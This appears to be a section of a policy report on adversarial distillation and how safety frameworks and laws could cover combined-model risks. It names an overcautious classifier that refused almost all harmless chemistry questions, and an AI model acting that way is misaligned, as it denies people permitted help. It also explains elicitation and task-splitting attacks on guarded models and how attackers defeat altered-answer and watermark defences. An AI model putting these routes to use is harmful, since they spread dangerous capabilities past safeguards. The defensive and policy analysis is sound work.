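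Calculating $\Delta(x)$ directly would take a training step and a full test of the proxy for every possible token, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

The vector $g$ is the direction in which the proxy's error rises fastest. The developer copies the proxy, moves the copy's weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compares it with the original. If the altered copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training a student on that token would tend to increase the student's error too. The developer computes $g$ once, and then each new token needs only one run of each model.

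Suppose, for example, that the teacher would write "therefore" with probability 50%, "so" with probability 40%, and something else with probability 10%. The temperature is 1, and $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is 0.5 for "so" and zero for everything else. The weight of "so" rises from 0.4 to $0.4 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.66$, and rescaling the three weights to add up to 100% gives it a probability of about 52%. One such change hardly matters to a reader, but a trace contains hundreds of them.

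Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Simply making the teacher more random did as much harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

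Almost any task can be used for $\ell$, so a developer could in principle try to stop other models from learning a dangerous subject from its model's outputs, while still letting them learn other subjects. That would suit a safety framework better than a general defence against copying. But Savani and colleagues' tests used mathematics, so they don't show whether this would work for chemistry or hacking.

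#### Tests that weakened the method

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 maths problems of the same kind, but their attacker deleted the repetitive passages that antidistillation sampling often produces. That alone raised the student above its original accuracy at every setting where the teacher still answered at least 70% of the problems correctly.

The attacker could also ask again after a wrong answer. With twice as many requests as problems, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at the three mildest settings. A developer can't easily forbid repeat requests, because honest users who get a wrong answer ask again too. At the stronger settings, an attacker still recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy with no more requests than an honest user would need.

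Some services let customers write the opening words of the model's answer. When the attacker began every answer with "First", the student gained about five more percentage points. Anthropic has removed this feature from its models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek offers it.

Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning after training students on a teacher's outputs. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two weaker settings, students that then received reinforcement learning did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than one trained without a teacher. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but mainly because the teacher had become so inaccurate. The researchers think that even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a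 commercial service.

#### Attempts to improve it

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to rewrite reasoning traces after the teacher has produced them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the main method raised the teacher's accuracy by as much as 34.7%, while antidistillation sampling lowered it. The student's accuracy fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. A simpler version that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect.

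Harvesters may notice that a trace has been tampered with, and the agencies say that Chinese developers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore takes ease of detection into account and alters only the few parts of a trace that most influence the answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) says that a teacher's accuracy is too narrow a measure of how much a defence degrades its output, since a trace can reach the right answer and still be unnatural or hard to use.

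Libon and colleagues point out that the trace-rewriting study and *Hiding in Plain Sight* both assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answer. Neither study included the later reinforcement learning that undid much of antidistillation sampling's effect. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence that preserves the meaning of a trace to fail eventually, because an attacker can rebuild the reasoning from that meaning. Removing some of the meaning would work better, but it would also withhold steps that a researcher asking for a proof needs.

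#### When the suspect is innocent

The agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected harvesters, which spares most customers. The damage then depends on how many suspects are innocent. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to harvesters, and its detector flags 90% of the harvesters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 harvesters and 9,990 honest customers, so more than 90% of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest customers.

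Altered answers are in some ways worse for these customers than a ban. Someone who is banned knows it and can complain, but someone who receives a subtly worse answer may rely on it. A slightly odd choice of words would do no harm, but a wrong figure in a chemical procedure or a flaw in code could. When a company is unsure about a customer, asking for proof of identity would be much safer.

Some customers also collect outputs in bulk with permission. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer tools for businesses to distil their own custom models. A detector that looks only for large, repetitive collections could flag these customers.

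The altered answers might also reach people who never dealt with the company. If Anthropic had altered the replies that Moonshot passed off as Kimi's, people using Kimi for everyday work would have received them.

### Fingerprints in the output

A fingerprint can help a developer show that someone has trained a model on its outputs, but it doesn't prevent harvesting. The fingerprint comes from a watermark in those outputs. A secret key and the last few tokens of the text determine which part of the vocabulary is on a "green list", so the list changes as the text goes on. The watermark makes the developer's model slightly more likely to choose green tokens, and a model trained on its text acquires a weaker form of the same bias.

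To test a suspect model, the developer gives it $n$ passages and measures how much probability it puts on green tokens on average, $g$. If the model has never learned from the marked text, $g$ should be close to $\gamma$, the green list's share of the vocabulary. If $g$ is higher, the chance of seeing such a result from an innocent model is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect puts an average of 55% of its probability on green tokens across 1,000 passages. Then $p = e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. At 52%, $p$ would be about 45%, which is no evidence.

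The ordinary watermark boosts every green token equally, including those a student would hardly ever write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a proxy student to put the boost where it will teach the habit best. They add to each token's score an amount proportional to

$$q(x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[x \in S] - L\big)$$

where $S$ is the green list, $q(x)$ is the proxy's probability for token $x$, $\mathbf{1}[x \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $L$ is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Likely green tokens gain the most, and likely tokens off the list lose the most.

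This lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01 with the teacher equally accurate on maths problems. The method also beat the ordinary watermark on dialogue and programming, and it worked when the developer didn't know the student's design. This is good evidence that the technique works under controlled conditions. A developer would want a much smaller $p$ before accusing a competitor, since testing 100 innocent models at the 0.01 level would implicate about one on average.

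Fingerprints would help with the disputed attributions of 2026, because a developer could run the test on an open-weight Kimi or Qwen model and let an independent examiner repeat it. However, the developer would need to have marked its outputs before the harvesting began, which would slightly lower their quality for everyone. Rewording is a more serious problem. Javaheri and colleagues note that watermarks often fail when someone rephrases the text, and their own reconstruction attack routinely rephrased everything. A match would also show only where the training data came from, and the student model might still be harmless.

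### What companies tell each other

A harvester can spread a campaign across several companies, or move to another when one closes his accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 23 February 2026 was meant to help developers recognise harvesting. It describes ways of collecting reasoning and judgements, as well as a method in which the harvester trains a second model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the second model can no longer do so. It also lists the abilities that harvesters seek most: scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, work with images, and general reasoning. The brief gives developers a shared vocabulary but recommends no particular defence.

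Companies also exchange details of actual campaigns. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI passed its findings about the July campaign to the Forum and government channels. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI also shares technical indicators with other model providers, which can use these traces to recognise the same network. Anthropic shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want companies to compare activity across cloud platforms and API aggregators, which resell access to many models, because one campaign may use several of these services.

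Sharing indicators between companies could expose a network that looks unremarkable to each company alone. But a customer whom one company wrongly suspects could lose access to several services without learning why. Shared indicators also help little against someone who has one genuine account with each company.

### Bought transcripts and ordinary questions

Account checks can't stop a harvester who buys transcripts, as SenseTime did. The original customers may have been honest, in which case the developer had nothing to detect and no reason to alter the answers. A fingerprint in every answer would remain unless the buyer reworded the text. Other transcripts are free. weijinresearch, a commentary on distillation attacks, points out that people post records of their sessions with AI agents on public sites, often with encrypted reasoning that they can't read or remove. OpenAI's new restrictions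 should make that reasoning much harder to recover for GPT-6.2, but the visible answers remain usable.

Small collections of harmless questions are even harder to stop. At the July campaign's rate of about four requests per user, a harvester could spread 5,000 chemistry questions over 1,250 accounts. One account might be enough, because about a thousand examples produced a significant gain in the chemistry experiments. A paying customer could collect that many in 20 days by asking 50 chemistry questions a day, without accessing the model's hidden reasoning or behaving differently from a chemistry student preparing for an exam.

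## What laws and codes require of the frameworks

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union accepts one as part of one way to comply with its AI Act. These rules list the topics a framework must cover but leave much of the content to the developer, so a company can comply without mentioning distillation or attacks that combine models. The main US federal bill on distillation would punish foreign companies that harvest model outputs but wouldn't change what a framework must contain.

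### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections, outside assessment, incidents and the security of unreleased weights.

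The ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover don't include distillation, training data or the use of one model alongside another. A developer must describe how it assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it chooses protections based on the result. If a developer found that answers harvested from its model could make another model dangerous, those protections could include limits on harvesting, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to check for this.

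The topic on security covers only the "unauthorized modification or transfer" of weights, so it doesn't cover what a student model learns from another model's answers. Harvesting these answers also mostly falls outside the duty to report incidents. A developer must report unauthorised access to its weights if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A developer wouldn't have to report even the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, unless catastrophic harm followed.

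The laws and codes cover data poisoning no better. The developer itself modifies the weights when it trains on poisoned text, so it is doubtful that a planted backdoor counts as an unauthorised modification.

#### Harm from two models together

SB 53 is more useful against split tasks that involve weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses much the same thresholds as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and requires only that the frontier model "materially contribute" to the harm. The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute. An open-weight model is software, so the definition still covers the risk when a guarded model does a material part of the work on a chemical weapon and an open-weight model does the rest.

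The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a person splits up a hacking task and directs each step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much the models helped.

It's less clear whether an elicitation attack counts. For weapons, the incident has to involve a frontier model "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing one. The student that provides this assistance usually won't be a frontier model, and its teacher, which is one, only answered questions about soap. California's attorney general could argue that the teacher's help reached the weapon through the student, and the developer could reply that teaching soap-making isn't assistance with a weapon.

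The developer might also rely on an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. The chemistry experiments weaken this defence somewhat, because school and undergraduate textbooks were no substitute for Claude's answers. The exclusion also doesn't cover information available only from another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same ones.

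#### Enforcement, and the problem with counting computation

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to comply with its own framework. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that promised in its framework to look for harvesters would be legally bound to do so, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the promise out. The law also protects employees responsible for managing critical incidents if they report a violation to the authorities.

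The student model itself is unlikely to be covered. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. One pass of the 9.7 million tokens from Claude through Llama 3.3 70B would then take

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (9.7 \times 10^6) \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, about one 25-millionth of the threshold. SB 53 adds the computation used to train the original model, but a model of this size would have to train on roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach $10^{26}$. A threshold based on computation is therefore especially likely to miss distilled models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes, which gives the state an opportunity to deal with this.

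### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, covered some distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also included any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million.

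This would have covered fewer models than it appears. The bill's duties applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that spent $20 million distilling somebody else's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the bill. The clause would mainly have affected large companies' smaller versions of their own models, and harvesters with very large budgets. The student model in the chemistry experiments would not have been covered anyway, since the researchers trained it on a handful of rented chips. The definition also required a student model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher.

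The bill's testing rules mattered more for combined attacks. A large developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how the company would test whether its model could "be combined with other software or be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The phrase about other software plainly fits a decomposition attack, and the rest fits distillation, though only if the student is itself a frontier model. The developer also had to record its tests, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

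Governor Kathy Hochul signed this bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The table compares the first bill with the Assembly text of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

| Subject | Bill as first passed | Amended text |
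|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | Covered if the final training run cost over $5 million in computing | Covered only above $10^{26}$ operations, like any other model |
| Testing | Must examine combination with other software and the creation of another frontier model | The developer describes its own thresholds and assessments |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent ban |
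| Misuse that the developer must report | Unauthorised use of a model, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Unauthorised access to weights, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The loss of the testing rule matters more than the loss of the distillation clause, because the rule would have made developers examine the guarded model's part in an attack, which is the part they can control. The change to incident reports also matters. Harvesting a model's outputs through fraudulent accounts is arguably unauthorised use, so the first bill would have required a developer with evidence that such a campaign had spread a dangerous skill to tell the state within 72 hours.

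The amended law covers the same ten topics as California's and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gaps, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also have the power to make rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. The office could use that power to make developers report harvesting campaigns without waiting for the legislature.

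### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for companies whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary in a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Companies that don't sign will have to show they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

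A company that signs must define tiers of risk and justify its criteria for accepting a risk. Before it puts a model on the EU market, it must identify the risks the model could cause, analyse their sources, write scenarios for them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and assess the risks again. It must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

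Several of these commitments give a developer reason to consider other companies' models. The developer must gather information that doesn't come from its own model, and the Code's suggested methods include studying what other models on the market can do. The developer must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One of the Code's examples of such grounds is that protections "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The release of an open-weight model that can make good use of a guarded model's harmless answers would fit that example, even if the guarded model hadn't changed.

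The Code is also the only one of these texts to name data poisoning. Its optional methods include reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. Such a review would probably miss poisoned data that looks innocuous.

The Code covers harvesting and elicitation less directly. It concerns risks "stemming from the model", so a company could claim that a stranger's student model creates a separate risk. That claim would be hard to defend, because signatories accept that every commitment should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The companies' own frameworks largely leave staff to interpret broad clauses, whereas under the Code an official can object that a narrow interpretation defeats the purpose.

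The Commission enforces the AI Act and uses the Code to judge whether a signatory has complied with the Act, but following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, so a European fine could be hundreds of times larger than a single penalty in California.

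### Federal measures on distillation

The federal proposals focus first on the companies that extract models. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill introduced on 15 April, would have the State Department identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. A committee of officials would decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could block their property in the United States. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a day before the White House issued its memorandum on distillation. The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

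The bill defines an extraction attack as the unauthorised use of a closed model to train or improve another model, where the user evades access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of requests and from coordination between accounts.

Like OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation, this definition covers harmless copies as well as dangerous ones, so it protects commercial secrets much better than it protects the public. It would cover a foreign group that collected 5,000 chemistry answers in breach of the terms, but officials could infer little about the group's purpose from its traffic. It would not cover an American who did the same, because the sanctions apply only to foreign persons. Decomposition attacks fall outside the definition because the attacker doesn't train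 a model. It is doubtful whether a company that buys transcripts from a vendor is covered, because the definition depends on how somebody queried the model.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) distinguishes three concerns: foreign competitors benefiting from American research without paying for it, military use, and distilled models inheriting a frontier system's capabilities but not all of its safeguards. Sanctions might reduce all three by making distillation more expensive. But officials wouldn't have to find that a distilled model had become dangerous before imposing them, or act any faster if it had.

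Other proposals have a similar emphasis. In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) announced a bill that would give model developers an exemption, apparently to let them cooperate against distillation, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. In August, Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act, which targets intellectual property infringement by Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends adding accountability mechanisms to the White House memorandum and amending the House bill to address how distillation relates to trade secret theft. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI isn't binding.

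The House bill could still affect frameworks indirectly. It would require the Commerce Department to publish best practices for detecting and preventing extraction. California and New York both require a framework to cover how the developer incorporates national standards and best practices agreed on by the industry. If enough companies adopted the department's advice, a large developer would have to address it in its framework, though it could explain why it does something else.

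### What one duty would change

Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the company "may additionally explore" combinations of models. If Meta's model refused 95% of dangerous biology questions, Meta could report that figure, never test the model in combination with others, and still be following its framework. New York's dropped testing rule could have required such a test.

Under the first New York bill, Meta would have had to describe a test. It might have written: "Before release, we give the same questions to an open-weight model that never refuses. We record how many it answers correctly alone and how many when it can also ask our model harmless questions." If the open-weight model answered 20% correctly alone and 50% with help, the 95% refusal rate would be unchanged, but Meta would have to consider a 30-point gain that the refusal rate did not show.

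California's law would then make the new sentences enforceable. Meta would have to run the test it had described and publish a summary of the result when it released the model, though it could redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. If it skipped the test, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The existing sentence creates no such risk because "may additionally explore" doesn't commit Meta to anything.

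## How frameworks could cover combined models

Jones and colleagues want developers to extend red-teaming beyond single models. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies vet people before giving them advanced scientific help, and that open-weight developers test for uplift before releasing a model. Neither team drafted these ideas as framework clauses. Such clauses would have to specify which models to test together, what result counts as a failure and how soon a test goes out of date.

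### Testing a new model with a partner

To follow Jones and colleagues' advice, a developer could test each new model together with the strongest open-weight models. An open-weight model that never refuses requests would attempt a set of harmful tasks, first alone and then with access to the new model. The new model's safeguards would stay on, because the aim is to measure how much useful help gets past them. Testers should also try splitting the tasks by hand, since a weak model may split them badly.

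A developer could also run an elicitation attack on its own model. It would collect answers that the model's safeguards allow, train an open-weight model on them and measure how much better the open-weight model becomes at harmful tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 4,035 answers to do this to a demonstration system. They say defenders should frequently reassess the uplift from these attacks, and running the attack on each new model is the most direct way to do that.

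A framework would have to state how hard the testers should try, because attackers can spend more to collect more data. It might set a budget of 10,000 answers and require the best training methods known at the time, including reinforcement learning. The testers would also need to train a control student on public research papers, so they could tell how much of the improvement came from the guarded model and how much an attacker could have got from the papers alone.

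### When a student crosses a threshold

The performance gap recovered is a relative measure, so a framework also needs a way to connect it to a threshold. Suppose that a test runs from 0 to 100 and the developer considers a score of $T$ dangerous. The open-weight model scores $W$ before training and the guarded model scores $S$. If training closes a share $g$ of the gap, the student's score is

$$F = W + g(S - W)$$

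Setting $F$ equal to $T$ gives the score at which the guarded model becomes a good enough teacher to make the student dangerous:

$$S = W + \frac{T - W}{g}$$

If $W = 40$, $T = 60$ and $g = 0.39$, the limit for the guarded model is $S = 40 + 20/0.39$, or about 91. The scores are invented, but $g$ is close to the result for Llama 3.3 70B. A 10-point improvement in the open-weight model, to $W = 50$, lowers $S$ by more than 15 points, to about 76.

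A guarded model that scores 80 would therefore pass at first and fail later, even though nobody had changed it. It would raise the first student to 55.6, below the threshold, and the second to 61.7, above it.

This calculation assumes that $g$ stays the same when the models change, which the experiments don't establish. With the same teacher, different students recovered between 24.7% and 38.8% of the gap. The grading method also matters, since Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% when the researchers scored it with rubrics. The table shows how much the answer depends on $g$ when $T = 60$.

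| Share of the gap recovered | Dangerous teacher score if $W = 40$ | Dangerous teacher score if $W = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 120 | 90 |
| 0.39 | 91 | 76 |
| 0.62 | 72 | 66 |

With the lowest value of $g$, a teacher would need to score 120 to make the weaker student dangerous, which is impossible on this test. With the highest value, a teacher that scores 72 could make the student dangerous.

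Recovery rose from 38.8% to 71.1% when Claude 4 Opus replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, but this doesn't show how $g$ changes either, because both figures measure progress towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude 4 Opus's lead over the untrained Llama was about 1.8 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (71.1/38.8), $g$ stayed constant. A smaller lead would mean that $g$ rose, and a larger one that it fell.

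The formula is therefore mainly useful for deciding which experiments to run. A developer could try a range of plausible values for $g$ and train a real student whenever any of them brings the result close to the threshold, but shouldn't use the formula to declare a model safe.

### How often to repeat the tests

Kaunismaa and colleagues don't say how often these reassessments should happen. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models can help set the interval.

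*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi in the 29 days since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

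Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened since GLM-5.2.

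Chinese models may fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that export controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation could leave them up to nine months behind. That figure is a projection, and the article doesn't separate the effects of the two.

None of these estimates covers chemistry or biology, so a developer would have to measure the lag in those fields itself. The estimates also compare open-weight models only with publicly available closed models. As Raschka notes, the companies that make the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

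If open-weight models trail guarded models by three to seven months, an open-weight model about as good as today's guarded model should appear within roughly that time. After that, an attacker has little reason to combine the two. The danger of combining a particular guarded model with open-weight models therefore comes mostly in the guarded model's first several months, as better open-weight models come out. A test repeated once a year could miss that whole period.

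A better rule would be to repeat the tests whenever a new open-weight model takes the lead on the relevant tasks, and every three months in any case, because someone may find a better way to train student models even if no new model appears. A developer would also repeat the tests for each new guarded model it builds, since a stronger teacher can make even an old open-weight model more dangerous.

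Testers need to measure the open-weight model alone each time, because some of these models can already do serious harm unaided. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If an attacker can already do a task without a guarded model, adding one increases the risk little.

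### Evidence that the other defences work

Companies usually describe their defences against harvesting by the number of accounts they closed or requests they blocked. Under a framework, they could instead measure how much a student model learns from whatever gets through. The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to test protections both individually and together, and this measurement would apply that advice to harvesting.

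One team of testers would open accounts as a harvester does and collect as many answers as possible before the developer's monitors stopped it. A second team would train a student model on those answers, finishing with reinforcement learning, which undid much of the effect of altered answers in earlier experiments. The developer would then compare this student with one trained on answers collected without obstacles. If the student trained on freely collected answers gained 20 points and the other gained 18, the defences would have prevented only a tenth of the transfer, even if the developer had closed many accounts.

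Vetting customers would work at an earlier stage, as would the bank-style "Know Your Customer" checks that Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity checks and different levels of access among its members' existing methods, so a framework could extend these to detailed laboratory procedures in the subjects that transfer best to weapons. The researchers admit that this strategy isn't perfect. A vetted customer could still pass on the answers, and an attacker whom one company turns away could try another.

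### Tests by open-weight developers

Kaunismaa and colleagues also want open-weight developers to test for uplift before release "while accounting for frontier improvements". This matters because developers can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and the teachers keep improving. In the example with $W = 50$, the student becomes dangerous once a guarded model scores about 76. If the best guarded model scores 70 on release day and the frontier rises by one point a month, the release would be safe for about six months.

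A developer that foresaw this could publish a weaker version or try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Removal might not help much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless training data, and that a small data set may be enough to restore removed knowledge.

Voluntary frameworks may not reach the developers whose tests matter most. Moonshot and Zhipu make some of the strongest open-weight models, but neither was among the twelve companies in METR's comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk didn't appear to cover open models.

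Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's help. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. It also judged those capabilities to be well below those of the best closed American models. An institute like CAISI could also train an open-weight model on answers from guarded models and warn the guarded models' developers about the result.

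The table compares the six changes.

| Change | Route it addresses | Who can act alone | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new model with open-weight partners | Split tasks | The guarded model's developer | The partner does hardly better with the new model than without it |
| Train a student on answers the safeguards allow | Harmless answers | The guarded model's developer | The student stays below the threshold |
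| Repeat both tests when a stronger open-weight model appears | Split tasks and harmless answers | The guarded model's developer | Up-to-date results for the strongest available partners |
| Require evidence that harvesting defences work | Harvested outputs and reasoning | The guarded model's developer | A student trained on what testers collect gains little |
| Restrict some scientific help to vetted users | Harmless answers, and split tasks in the same subject | Each company, for its own service | Unvetted testers can't collect a useful data set, and honest scientists soon get access |
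| Test open-weight models for later uplift | Harmless answers and harvested outputs | The open-weight developer, or a government institute after release | The student stays below the threshold even with the teachers expected over the next year or more |

None of these changes deals with poisoned data. Before training a large model on any model-written text from outside, a developer could train a small model on that text and check whether its behaviour changes. This would catch some hidden preferences, but probably not backdoors.

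### Objections to wider testing

Testing pairs of models could become expensive. With twenty open-weight models, a developer would have twenty pairs to test for each new guarded model, even before training any students. But Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the strength of either model, so a developer could cover most of the risk with a few strong partners. It should test more than one because Llama 2 70B gained far more from Claude 3 Opus than Mixtral did, even though Mixtral was better alone. Training the students is also cheap by a frontier developer's standards, as it was in the chemistry experiments. Expert grading probably costs more, so a developer could grade most answers automatically and use experts only for results near the threshold.

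Scientists have more reason to worry about what a company does after the tests. The Frontier Model Forum says removing all knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses would severely reduce a model's value for science, medicine and security. The classifier system that refused almost every harmless chemistry question shows how far a cautious company might go. Maldonado has a similar concern about the federal bill on model theft, and wants Congress to change it so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

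The tests don't restrict scientists' access to models, and the results could sometimes justify fewer restrictions. If a student model trained on another model's answers about organic chemistry did no better than one trained on public papers, the company would have little reason to withhold those answers. If the student did much better, the company could ask for identification only from people who want hundreds of detailed procedures. An attacker could get around that limit by using several accounts, so its effectiveness would depend on the company's ability to link them.

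Developers may also object that they shouldn't have to answer for another company's model. A combined test doesn't require this, because it counts only what the guarded model adds to what the open-weight model can do alone. The objection is stronger when several guarded models give equally useful answers, because a company that restricts its own model then achieves little if attackers can use another. The company could still publish the finding, which would give the other companies and their regulators a reason to act.

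The training test is itself risky because it could create the kind of model that the framework is meant to prevent. But developers already test versions of their best models that rarely refuse, and a student model will usually be less capable than those. Developers could store the student as securely as those versions and delete it after grading.

Publishing the method is probably riskier than keeping the student for a few weeks. Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could help attackers in the short term. They published it because keeping a weakness secret doesn't stop attackers from finding it, but they left out dangerous details. A company could likewise publish the scores and the size of the data set, and show the questions only to independent reviewers.

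### Competition law

Companies may hesitate to share what they learn because US antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to keep the law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), the bill would give developers a defence in court if they cooperated in good faith and only on certain security risks, including distillation. The office argues that current law protects companies that share information on cyber threats but offers no equivalent protection for sharing information on AI threats.

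Antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, compared combining regulation with an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. In 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

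In April 2026, Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information to detect adversarial distillation. Such sharing still carries a risk of private lawsuits, because official guidance doesn't bind the courts. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new suit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress.

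That suit concerns the pace of development, which is much closer to the usual subject of antitrust law than a list of suspicious accounts is. Companies could probably share signs that someone has split a task across models, or the results of a combined test, with fairly low antitrust risk if they left out prices, customers' business details and release plans. An agreement to withhold the same scientific answers or delay the same kind of model would be harder to defend.

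Most of the proposed tests don't require an agreement, because a developer can download the open-weight model and run the test alone. Cooperation matters most when an attacker divides a task between two guarded services, since testing one company's model with an open-weight model wouldn't reveal this kind of attack.
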